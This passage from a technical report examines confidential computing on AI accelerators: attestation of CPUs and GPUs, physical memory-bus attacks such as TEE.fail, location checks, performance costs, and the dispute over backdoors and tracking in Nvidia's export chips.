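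7. It makes sure that both reports belong to one machine and one session. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the CPU report with the nonce. It also checks the GPU report itself and opens an encrypted session with that GPU. Without these ties, the provider could show the CPU report of one machine and the GPU report of another, then run the model on a third.
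8. Only now does the company encrypt the model's key with the virtual machine's public key and send it. A check that failed after this point would come too late, because the company can't take back a key that the provider has already copied.

The link between the CPU and GPU reports is weaker than it looks. On Intel machines, a protected program called the quoting enclave confirms that the CPU's raw report came from the same host before signing it, according to Intel. The GPU has no equivalent step, and its report covers firmware and driver versions but not the computer it is plugged into. The company checking the reports believes they belong together because the CPU report shows that a known program was running in the virtual machine, and that program matched them. The match can't be trusted if someone can forge the CPU report.

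Comparing measurements is also weak in practice because the customer may not know what the measured code does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares the large clouds on this point. Google signs the measurements of its virtual machine firmware but doesn't publish the source, so a match shows only that the firmware is the one Google meant to run. On Microsoft's Azure, the main TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software underneath the customer's operating system.

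The post also describes an attack called BadAML, which uses configuration tables that the host passes to a virtual machine at start-up. These tables can contain code that the guest's operating system runs with full access to the guest's memory. Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer could verify the firmware and still run hostile code from the host.

### What Nvidia's report covers

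Nvidia has published little about how its confidential mode works inside the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of it by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique identity key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, much as in the DICE scheme, and uses it to sign attestation reports. Five certificates link this second key to Nvidia. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies the other three, including the root certificate. Because the driver could be compromised, the checking program uses its own copy of the root instead.

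The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The checking program downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. Nvidia certifies the device, signs its firmware, publishes these reference values and runs the revocation service. This is convenient for customers, but it means that none of these checks is independent of Nvidia.

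Once the GPU has passed attestation, the driver can start sending it data. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches it from there, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret over SPDM. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it, 32 of which protect bulk copies.

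Data inside the protected region are not encrypted. A firewall protects them by blocking requests from the host. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main block of control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia doesn't document what all of those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is dangerous.

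Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data also stay encrypted in GPU memory. But they measured speed and took the security as given, and their list of what is encrypted includes only the links into and between GPUs. The firewall account is probably right for both generations.

A firewall barely slows the accelerator and works well against a host that requests data over the normal connection. It doesn't protect against a malicious HBM stack, which holds the weights in readable form, or against bit flips from Rowhammer. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe the memory or wiring, on the grounds that this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

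Gu and colleagues also found that some information still leaked on the way to the GPU. The driver encrypted the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but left their metadata readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host could watch those pointers, or change them to repeat, skip or reorder commands. The signals that indicate when the GPU has finished erasing old data were also unprotected, so a host might fake one.

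The team did not use any of these leaks to steal a model, and it reported them to Nvidia. It could not examine the path that carries most user data and model weights, because the software for that path is closed-source.

### Reading a key off the memory bus

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the whole procedure without breaking the GPU. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a probe that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The paper calls the probe an interposer, but it is unrelated to the layer under chiplets. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser.

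The CPU encrypts everything on those wires with AES-XTS, a deterministic method whose output depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Someone watching the wires can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address, even without being able to decrypt it.

Recognising values is enough to steal a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer picks a secret one-time number k and publishes two numbers, r and s, such that

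s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n),

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can work out the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n).

To calculate r, the CPU multiplies a point on a curve by k. A standard shortcut is to prepare a table of multiples of the point, then go through k a few bits at a time and fetch the matching entry for each group. With groups of four bits, for example, a 256-bit k requires 64 fetches from a table of 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched each fetched value against it. Each match revealed one group of bits, so they could recover k by watching a single signing operation.

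The researchers took the key of an Intel program that certifies every TDX report from a machine, as well as every report from SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. The machine had all of Intel's updates and its best trust status, "UpToDate". With the key, the researchers could sign any report on any computer, even with no protection running.

They then used a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. An attacker's unprotected program can pass the customer's nonce to a genuine confidential GPU elsewhere and send back its answer, while the forged CPU report makes the program appear protected. Every check succeeds, so the customer sends its secrets to a machine whose owner can read them. The researchers demonstrated this with a notebook server and a front end for a language model, both running on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala. The attack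 worked even though Nvidia's keys were never exposed.

The attack is harder than its price suggests. The probe could monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least 16 to enable TDX. The researchers had to work out which addresses went to which module, alter the operating system so that the data they wanted landed on the right one, and keep forcing the CPU to fetch it from memory instead of its cache. An attacker therefore needs both access to the machine and control of the host's software, which a dishonest provider has but a burglar probably doesn't. Reports differ on how long the attack takes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes, and the Ritual employee's post gives about 15.

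TEE.fail also worked on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but the feature can't hide the ciphertext from a probe on the wires. The researchers recovered signing keys from a widely used encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine.

Two related attacks appeared shortly before it.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
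|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted traffic |
| Parts cost | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Shown against | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

WireTap, by largely the same group as TEE.fail, obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. The group used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data private inside SGX, and received the secret seed shared among the network's members.

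Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes the traffic instead of just recording it. Some processors check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The device behaves normally during that check. Later, the attacker flips a switch and the device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to a statement on its designers' website quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt the encrypted memory or restore an old version of it. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

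### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) cited a 2021 publication that set these limits and said it would not enter the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and added the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gave the Battering RAM team the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

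The companies had already published these limits, as they say, and a guarded data centre does keep most physical attackers away from the servers. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider, whose own staff are best placed to fit a probe. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for Nvidia's GPUs in which the attacker may have physical access to the host and can tamper with the link to the GPU. That protection depends on a trustworthy CPU, so a customer who buys both is protected only against the attacks that the CPU maker promises to stop.

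Makers sometimes address attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware against it in December 2025, probably because firmware could fix it. By contrast, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with a microcode update.

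Older SGX processors for personal computers were better protected because they mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so the same data looked different each time it was written. This method could protect only 512 MB of memory. Servers needed up to 1 TB, so Intel dropped the changing value and the replay protection it provided.

Intel recommends an existing mode that attaches a cryptographic check to data in memory. It should help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. However, it is available only on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which use DDR5, and the researchers demonstrated Battering RAM on DDR4 machines. The mode also does not stop an attacker from recognising repeated ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic for now.

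### Proving where the machine is

If the chip can't resist a physical probe, the customer can ask for evidence that nobody can attach one. Keeping an uncompromised machine in a guarded building isn't enough by itself, because a key stolen from an unguarded server elsewhere can sign reports that appear to come from an uncompromised machine. The customer has to accept reports only from particular CPUs and know who controls them.

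In the simplest version, which Chuang and colleagues suggest, customers list individual CPUs in secure locations and refuse to give secrets to any others. Several blockchain projects were implementing this or a similar check in 2026. Under one scheme, Proof of Cloud, people go to confirm that a given provider has a given CPU, which is convincing but slow. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system the TEE.fail team attacked, replied that its production system was unaffected. It said that the demonstration used a non-production copy in a laboratory and that its threat model already allowed for such attacks.

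Intel is working on a version that needs no visits. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft of July 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. Each TDX report already contains an identifier for the processor it came from. The customer checks that this identifier matches the one in the statement, and that the named owner is the cloud company the customer is paying. The owner or another party that manages the machines, rather than Intel, signs the statement.

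These statements can go out of date. The draft has no built-in way to revoke one, and Intel's tool makes them valid for five years unless the signer chooses a shorter period. If a cloud company sold a server with three years left on its statement, the statement would remain valid even though the machine had a new owner. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so the seller should do one before the sale.

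Adoption is at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first release of the tool that extracts identifiers from processors and from reports, but extracting them is only preparation for signing a statement. The Ritual employee wrote that no one had announced an equivalent for AMD, and that Azure already signed something similar for its confidential virtual machines while Google did not do so for ordinary ones.

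A reader of that post asked whether it meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that current TEEs can't protect a machine in an attacker's hands, so someone has to vouch for the building's security. That seems right, though it means giving up part of what confidential computing was supposed to offer. The customer still gains some protection, because a provider's administrators can't read the data with a few commands, and a physical attack requires several people to bring equipment past guards and leave no trace.

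Physical location can also be estimated from network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that takes time t can't have come from further away than

r = ½ × t × 200,000 km/s.

If a machine replies in 0.79 milliseconds, it must be within 79 kilometres of the point that sent the request. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed replies from a rented B200 to 169 measurement points around the world. After they discarded one impossible reading, the rest placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named. The test also ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

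This is much too coarse to defend against TEE.fail, since a circle with a radius of 44 kilometres can contain both a guarded data centre and many garages. A provider could also put a relay near the claimed site to answer the timing requests while the GPU is somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay respond that they also identify the GPU by measuring tiny differences in how quickly each of its processing units reaches memory. But the network test timed replies from the host, not the GPU, so recording both results in one certificate doesn't prove that they came from the same place.

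The memory timings are more useful for checking whether a provider has supplied the GPU model it is charging for. Customers may want this check because many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer no attestation. On the B200, the timings split the processing units into two equal groups of 74, because reaching memory attached to the other die took about 30 extra clock cycles. A V100, which has one die, showed no split. The method distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but Alpay and Alpay did not test it on two cards of the same model.

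Knowing where the hardware is doesn't protect against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the report-signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors without touching the machine. Someone with that secret could presumably calculate the keys for later firmware versions too, which would explain the title. Tom's Hardware reports on another 2026 attack, Fabricked, which interferes during startup with AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor. It let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge reports, and it succeeded every time. A cloud company's signature on the hardware would be accurate in both cases but wouldn't prevent either attack.

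### What confidential mode costs

Customers who accept these limits also lose some speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compares Nvidia's B300 in normal and confidential modes.

| Test on one B300 or its server | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | 1,573.70 trillion operations/s | 1,569.81 trillion operations/s | −0.2% |
| Access to GPU memory | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | −9% |
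| Copying to the GPU, one context | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s | −80% |
| Copying to the GPU, several processes | 55.55 GB/s | 34.18 GB/s | −38% |
| Answering requests at a low fixed rate | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1% |
| Busy server, Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| Busy server, Gemma-4-26B | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |

In confidential mode, multiplication runs at 0.998 of its normal speed because the GPU doesn't encrypt the data it is working on. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Copies within one context (a program's workspace on the GPU) have to run one at a time in this mode, so adding contexts recovers some of the speed.

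Software that serves language models makes the slowdown in confidential mode worse than it needs to be. For each new token, the widely used program vLLM sends several small pieces of data to the GPU and tries to overlap these copies with other work. The copies can't overlap in confidential mode, so the extra work of arranging this brings no benefit. In a separate test with the Qwen model, Yin and Wang turned off the overlap option, and throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Normal mode reached 4,522, so changing this one setting recovered 57% of the loss.

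Software has an even bigger effect on model loading. The default loader took 287 seconds to put the 59 GiB of GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300, and an improved one took 8.4 seconds. Yin and Wang call this a 34-fold slowdown in their abstract, but both times are for confidential mode, so the ratio measures the gain from better software, not the slowdown caused by confidential mode. At 11.26 GB/s, copying the model would take less than six seconds. About 90% of the time saved came from switching to an existing faster loader, before Yin and Wang made any change specific to confidential mode. The 8.4 seconds excludes several seconds of preparation that their loader does in advance.

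Asad and Grunseid measured smaller performance losses on the B200: 1–3% for a well-configured server, 30–40% for some unmodified software, and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. They traced much of the slowdown to sending commands to the GPU rather than moving data. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. Their test program sent 181 commands for each token step, which made the step 2.4 times slower. When they recorded all the commands in advance and launched them together, the step was only 4% slower. Training loses more than a well-configured server because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and confidential mode encrypts that traffic too.

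The two studies agree that confidential computing barely slows calculation but greatly slows data movement, and their different totals mostly reflect different models and settings. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time, and most of their figures come from single runs, so the large effects are credible but a difference of 1% or 2% is not. Asad and Grunseid repeated some of their tests five times. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both pairs have a reason to want the slowdown to look manageable. Yin and Wang nevertheless published performance losses of over a quarter. They also found that the relative loss grows as GPUs get faster. The same software lost about 10% of its performance on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300.

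### Several GPUs and a switch nobody can check

A large model needs several GPUs, and their traffic passes through switch chips. In a B300 server, eight GPUs share two switches, and the provider can divide the GPUs among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, decides which GPUs can reach each other and writes the routes into the switches. On Nvidia's earlier Hopper servers, a customer who wanted several GPUs for confidential computing had to take all the connected GPUs, so no other customer shared the switches.

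The newer arrangement worked well in Yin and Wang's tests. When they ran confidential workloads for two customers at once, each customer saw only its own two GPUs. In another test, data moved between a customer's two GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as a single context could copy data from the CPU.

But those customers can't fully verify what they are connected to. They can check the CPU and each GPU and see whether the connections appear healthy, but they can't check which version of Fabric Manager the provider is running, how the provider has configured it, or what routes it has written. An IETF page shows that Nvidia publishes reference values for some switch firmware. These could help a little, but a measurement of that firmware wouldn't include routes that another program adds later.

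Encryption between the GPUs should prevent a GPU outside the group from reading a message that reaches it by mistake. A dishonest provider could still cut or delay the traffic, or count messages to learn about the workload. Nobody has published an attack that uses the routes, but a customer with several GPUs has to trust the provider about them, unlike a customer with a single GPU on an ordinary connection.

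Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own confidential virtual machine, so that customers can attest it like any other program. They also suggest signing the routes it writes. Until then, a customer with a very sensitive model could rent all eight GPUs, which would remove the other tenants but leave the provider in control of the switches.

### A genuine key in a bad die

Even a perfect set of reports shows only that a device holds a key its maker certified and that it recorded certain measurements of its firmware. TEE.fail shows that the key may also exist outside that device. Even if it doesn't, the measured firmware can still have bugs, and the circuits that compute and sign the measurements are part of the silicon whose trustworthiness is in question.

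A hardware Trojan therefore doesn't affect the result. Suppose that a fraction t of all genuine H100s contain one. A die with a Trojan has a real key and starts the real firmware, so it passes with the same probability p as a clean die. The chance that a GPU contains a Trojan, given that it has passed, is

t·p / (t·p + (1 − t)·p) = t,

which is what it was before the check. Repeating the check doesn't change this, and neither does a longer nonce or a better certificate. Attestation makes it much less likely that the GPU is a fake or is running altered firmware, but a customer who was worried about the factory should be exactly as worried afterwards.

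A successful check could even make a Trojan more useful to the person who planted it. The company in the example would never send its key to an unverified machine, but it sends the key once the reports pass. The weights end up unencrypted in the memory of a GPU whose Trojan may have been dormant until then.

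## Judging the maker: backdoor disputes and government rules

An accelerator can pass every available check and still leave its buyer dependent on the company that designed it. The designer knows the circuits better than any inspector. It also holds the key that signs the firmware, so it could change the chip's behavior years after the sale.

A government might order the company to use that key. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a US court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would let investigators keep guessing the passcode of a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case when it found another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order. Chinese companies face at least as much pressure, because a 2017 law obliges them to support state intelligence work.

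### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a slower version of Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain what the agency called "backdoor security risks" in the chip, TRT World (2025) reported. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News.

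The CAC gave two reasons, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It said that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that US experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia chips were mature.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
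| The H20 poses a backdoor risk | The CAC | The lawmakers' proposals and the unnamed experts, but no circuit, firmware version or test result |
| Tracking and remote shutdown are mature | Unnamed US experts, according to the CAC | Public remarks that tracking is feasible, but no demonstration on an H20 |
| Nvidia's chips have no backdoors or kill switches | Nvidia | The company's word and its arguments against such features |

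The second claim is partly right, but it doesn't prove the first. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a US congressman who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The CAC may have had these remarks in mind, but they describe what Nvidia could build from existing parts, not a function already running in the H20.

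Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and later published a longer reply. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This is a plausible account of Nvidia's interests, but the reply includes no firmware source code or audit report that a sceptic could check. Even with these, Nvidia could not have proved its claim completely, because no inspection can rule out a Trojan with a rare enough trigger.

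The summons was not a finding of guilt either. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Chinese experts who supported the CAC, but even they discussed the consequences "if" the risks were real. No technical finding against the H20 appears to have become public since, so the backdoor remains an unproved allegation.

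The dispute still affected sales. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Yet in November 2026 a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents found Chinese projects worth about $3.2 billion that were tied to restricted Nvidia processors, according to *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. Some projects were only plans, so the total doesn't measure how many chips arrived. The projects do suggest that these buyers either didn't believe the allegation or thought the chips were worth the risk.

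### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The tracking that US lawmakers proposed relies on network delays, like the test that located a rented B200, and does not need GPS. A trusted server at a known place times the chip's replies. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites the former engineer Tim Fist as saying that this would show which country a chip is in.

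Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes a 10-millisecond round trip with a server must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. If the server is in Singapore, that reply time would rule out Shanghai, which is roughly 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

Distance alone is less helpful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to be sure that the chip had not crossed the border. This limit is based on the speed of light in ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

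A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Tampering with the connection can add delay but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so a smuggler can't make a distant chip look close by tampering alone.

The server also needs to know which chip replied, so the chip signs a fresh nonce with its certified key, as in attestation. If computing a signature takes 5 milliseconds, the chip's maximum possible distance from the server grows by 500 kilometres. The server can't safely subtract that time, because someone who had stolen the key could sign faster on another computer. In a better design, the server and chip agree on a temporary key first, so the timed reply needs only a very quick calculation.

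Someone who stole the chip's key could defeat the check by answering from a computer next to the server while the chip ran elsewhere. TEE.fail exposed keys of this kind on Intel processors, but not on Nvidia's. The check also has to time the GPU itself; the B200 test timed only the host.

Instead of faking a reply, a smuggler can more simply disconnect the chip or move it between checks. A restricted company can also rent a chip that stays in an approved country and use it over the internet, which a location check would not detect.

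The records could be misused as well. A database of every exported accelerator would reveal where companies and governments keep their computing power, which would interest spies and competitors. Someone who controlled the trusted servers could also falsely report that a customer had moved its chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among its sponsors. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved in March 2026 would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

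Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill. Under this June text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre accelerators. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the product. Commerce could accept any of the following:

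- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmation by a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks using timed replies to a trusted server
- another method that gives significant confidence

Only the location checks necessarily involve software on the machine, so an exporter could satisfy the law without adding any function to the chip.

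The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes for location checks, or features that restrict where a chip works. It does not forbid them either, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Commerce would have to study stronger measures within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could require them up to two years later. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry about what a later rule might add.

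Congress has made the bill slower and weaker in some respects. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the first deadline was 180 days in the May 2025 version. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, quotes a March 2026 text that required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail the check. In the June text, the rule "may" include that duty. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an operator could hide evidence beforehand. A regulator could fix this without new technology.

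Pressure on Congress to act grew in late 2026, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Nvidia's board investigated and concluded that no company secrets were compromised. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

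The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that day that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted, so the requirements were not law. Negotiators had softened at least one other chip measure, and some details of the June text may also have changed.

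### What Nvidia has released

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the requirements were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

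Nvidia's own software supports Foster's basic point. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built a feature that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the feature would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the delay in its communications.

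Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that customers can choose to install. Nvidia says the service's data collection is read-only and the service cannot change a GPU's settings. It also says customers can inspect the public source code of the program that collects the data.

This openness should reassure an honest customer about the monitoring program, but it reveals nothing about the GPU's closed firmware. The service is also a poor way to catch smugglers, who have no reason to install it. It monitors Hopper GPUs, but Converge Digest reports that its GPU attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Attestation would therefore exclude the H20, as well as the H100 and H200 that appear in the Chinese procurement documents, because all three are Hopper chips.

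### Is the deterrent worth the added risk?

Supporters of location checks can cite large-scale smuggling. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Even an imperfect location check can help investigators. If 500 chips sold to one company in Malaysia all stop replying, inspectors know which building to visit. False shipping papers need to work only once, but smugglers would have to evade a location check for as long as they used the chips.

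The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also makes a commercial argument, that reliable checks could let the government relax some export controls and approve larger shipments. Three companies that support the bill, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, also predict more sales and faster approvals, but they develop tracking technology and would profit from a mandate.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, answers the complaint about untested technology by citing working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. It objects that trade associations want location checks validated at global scale before they are deployed, which is impossible without deploying them. That criticism is fair, but prototypes don't show how a check would perform against well-funded smugglers. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company tracks its own TPUs in a similar way, according to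 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is a commercial precedent, but Google owns those chips, so it doesn't have to persuade a suspicious customer to accept the tracking.

Nvidia's main historical argument against mandated access is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. The chip's best-known technical flaw let users escape surveillance but did not let hackers read their calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge the data that gave the government access, because it was protected by a 16-bit checksum that took only about 65,000 tries on average to defeat. Clipper therefore supports the concern that people will evade a mandated control at least as well as it supports Nvidia's concern that hackers will exploit one.

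Nvidia's objection is strongest against remote shutdown. An attacker who obtained the shutdown key could stop thousands of accelerators at once, including those in hospitals. A location check that only sends replies is much less dangerous, but it still adds code that handles network messages and uses a valuable key, so a bug could give an attacker a new way in. Buyers also can't easily confirm that a future update won't expand what the check can do.

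The loss of trust has already begun. The CAC cited US lawmakers' proposals as a reason to suspect the H20 before Congress had passed any of them. A government that wants other countries to depend on its chips has to take this loss of trust into account, even if engineers make the location check completely safe.

A check that reports location but can't control the chip seems defensible for exports with a high risk of diversion, especially if customers can choose inspections instead. The case for mandatory remote shutdown is much weaker, because one stolen key or one disputed order could affect every customer.

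### Rules that choose suppliers

Governments can avoid some of these technical questions by restricting whom they buy from. US defence legislation for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 similarly restricts agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. CXMT makes DRAM, so the rule could matter for an accelerator's memory as well as its processor.

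China has used its own security rules against foreign suppliers. In May 2023 the CAC announced that Micron's products had failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The CAC published no technical details. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones.

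These rules have an advantage over testing. A supplier whose chips are clean today could receive a secret order next year, which inspecting today's chips can't reveal. Refusing the supplier avoids that risk. But a government can also use security as an excuse to protect local industry, and outsiders can't tell the difference if it doesn't publish evidence for a ban. An agency also has to trace every component to enforce a chip ban, which is difficult when one memory stack contains a dozen dies.

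Trusted-foundry programmes approve trusted suppliers instead of banning untrusted ones. The US Defense Department started its programme in 2004 with IBM's factories and later accredited companies for other steps, such as design and packaging. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories in 2015 and stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018. It can make an interposer or a small security chiplet, but not compute dies like the MI455X's, which use a 2-nanometre process.

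Moving advanced production to the buyer's country gives its government legal power over the factory and lets it vet the staff. It also reduces the risk that a war or blockade cuts off supply. But a domestic factory will still manufacture a Trojan that is already in the design. The accelerator may still contain licensed circuits and memory from abroad, and its firmware can change after it leaves the factory. In October 2025, when Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, TSMC still did its advanced packaging in Taiwan.

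"Domestic" also means different things to different buyers. Production in Arizona might reassure the Pentagon, but it would not reassure a Chinese company that fears an order from Washington. A Chinese accelerator would remove that fear but leave the company exposed to orders from Beijing.

### What a maker can offer a sceptical buyer

A maker can start by publishing the parts that control everything else, as Caliptra's developers have done for their root of trust. Source code is much more useful with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same firmware file. The buyer can then hash that file and compare the hash with the measurement in the chip's attestation report. A match would show that the published source code corresponds to the reported firmware, as long as the chip's report is accurate.

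Some makers won't publish their source code but can show it to an outside auditor. Britain tried this with Huawei from 2010, through an evaluation centre that Huawei paid for and British officials supervised. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that Huawei's engineering had serious defects, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The evaluators also struggled to confirm that the code they inspected matched the software running in real networks. An accelerator maker should therefore give auditors the build system as well as the code, and repeat the audit for each important release.

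Independent signing keys, such as the owner's key in Caliptra, help protect against updates that a government compels the maker to sign. The second key could belong to an auditor in another country, so that a government would have to compel both signers. The maker could also put every release in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and the chip could reject firmware that isn't in the log. Nobody could then install a secret update for one customer without leaving public evidence. A second signature slows urgent security fixes, so the signers would need to agree on an emergency procedure in advance.

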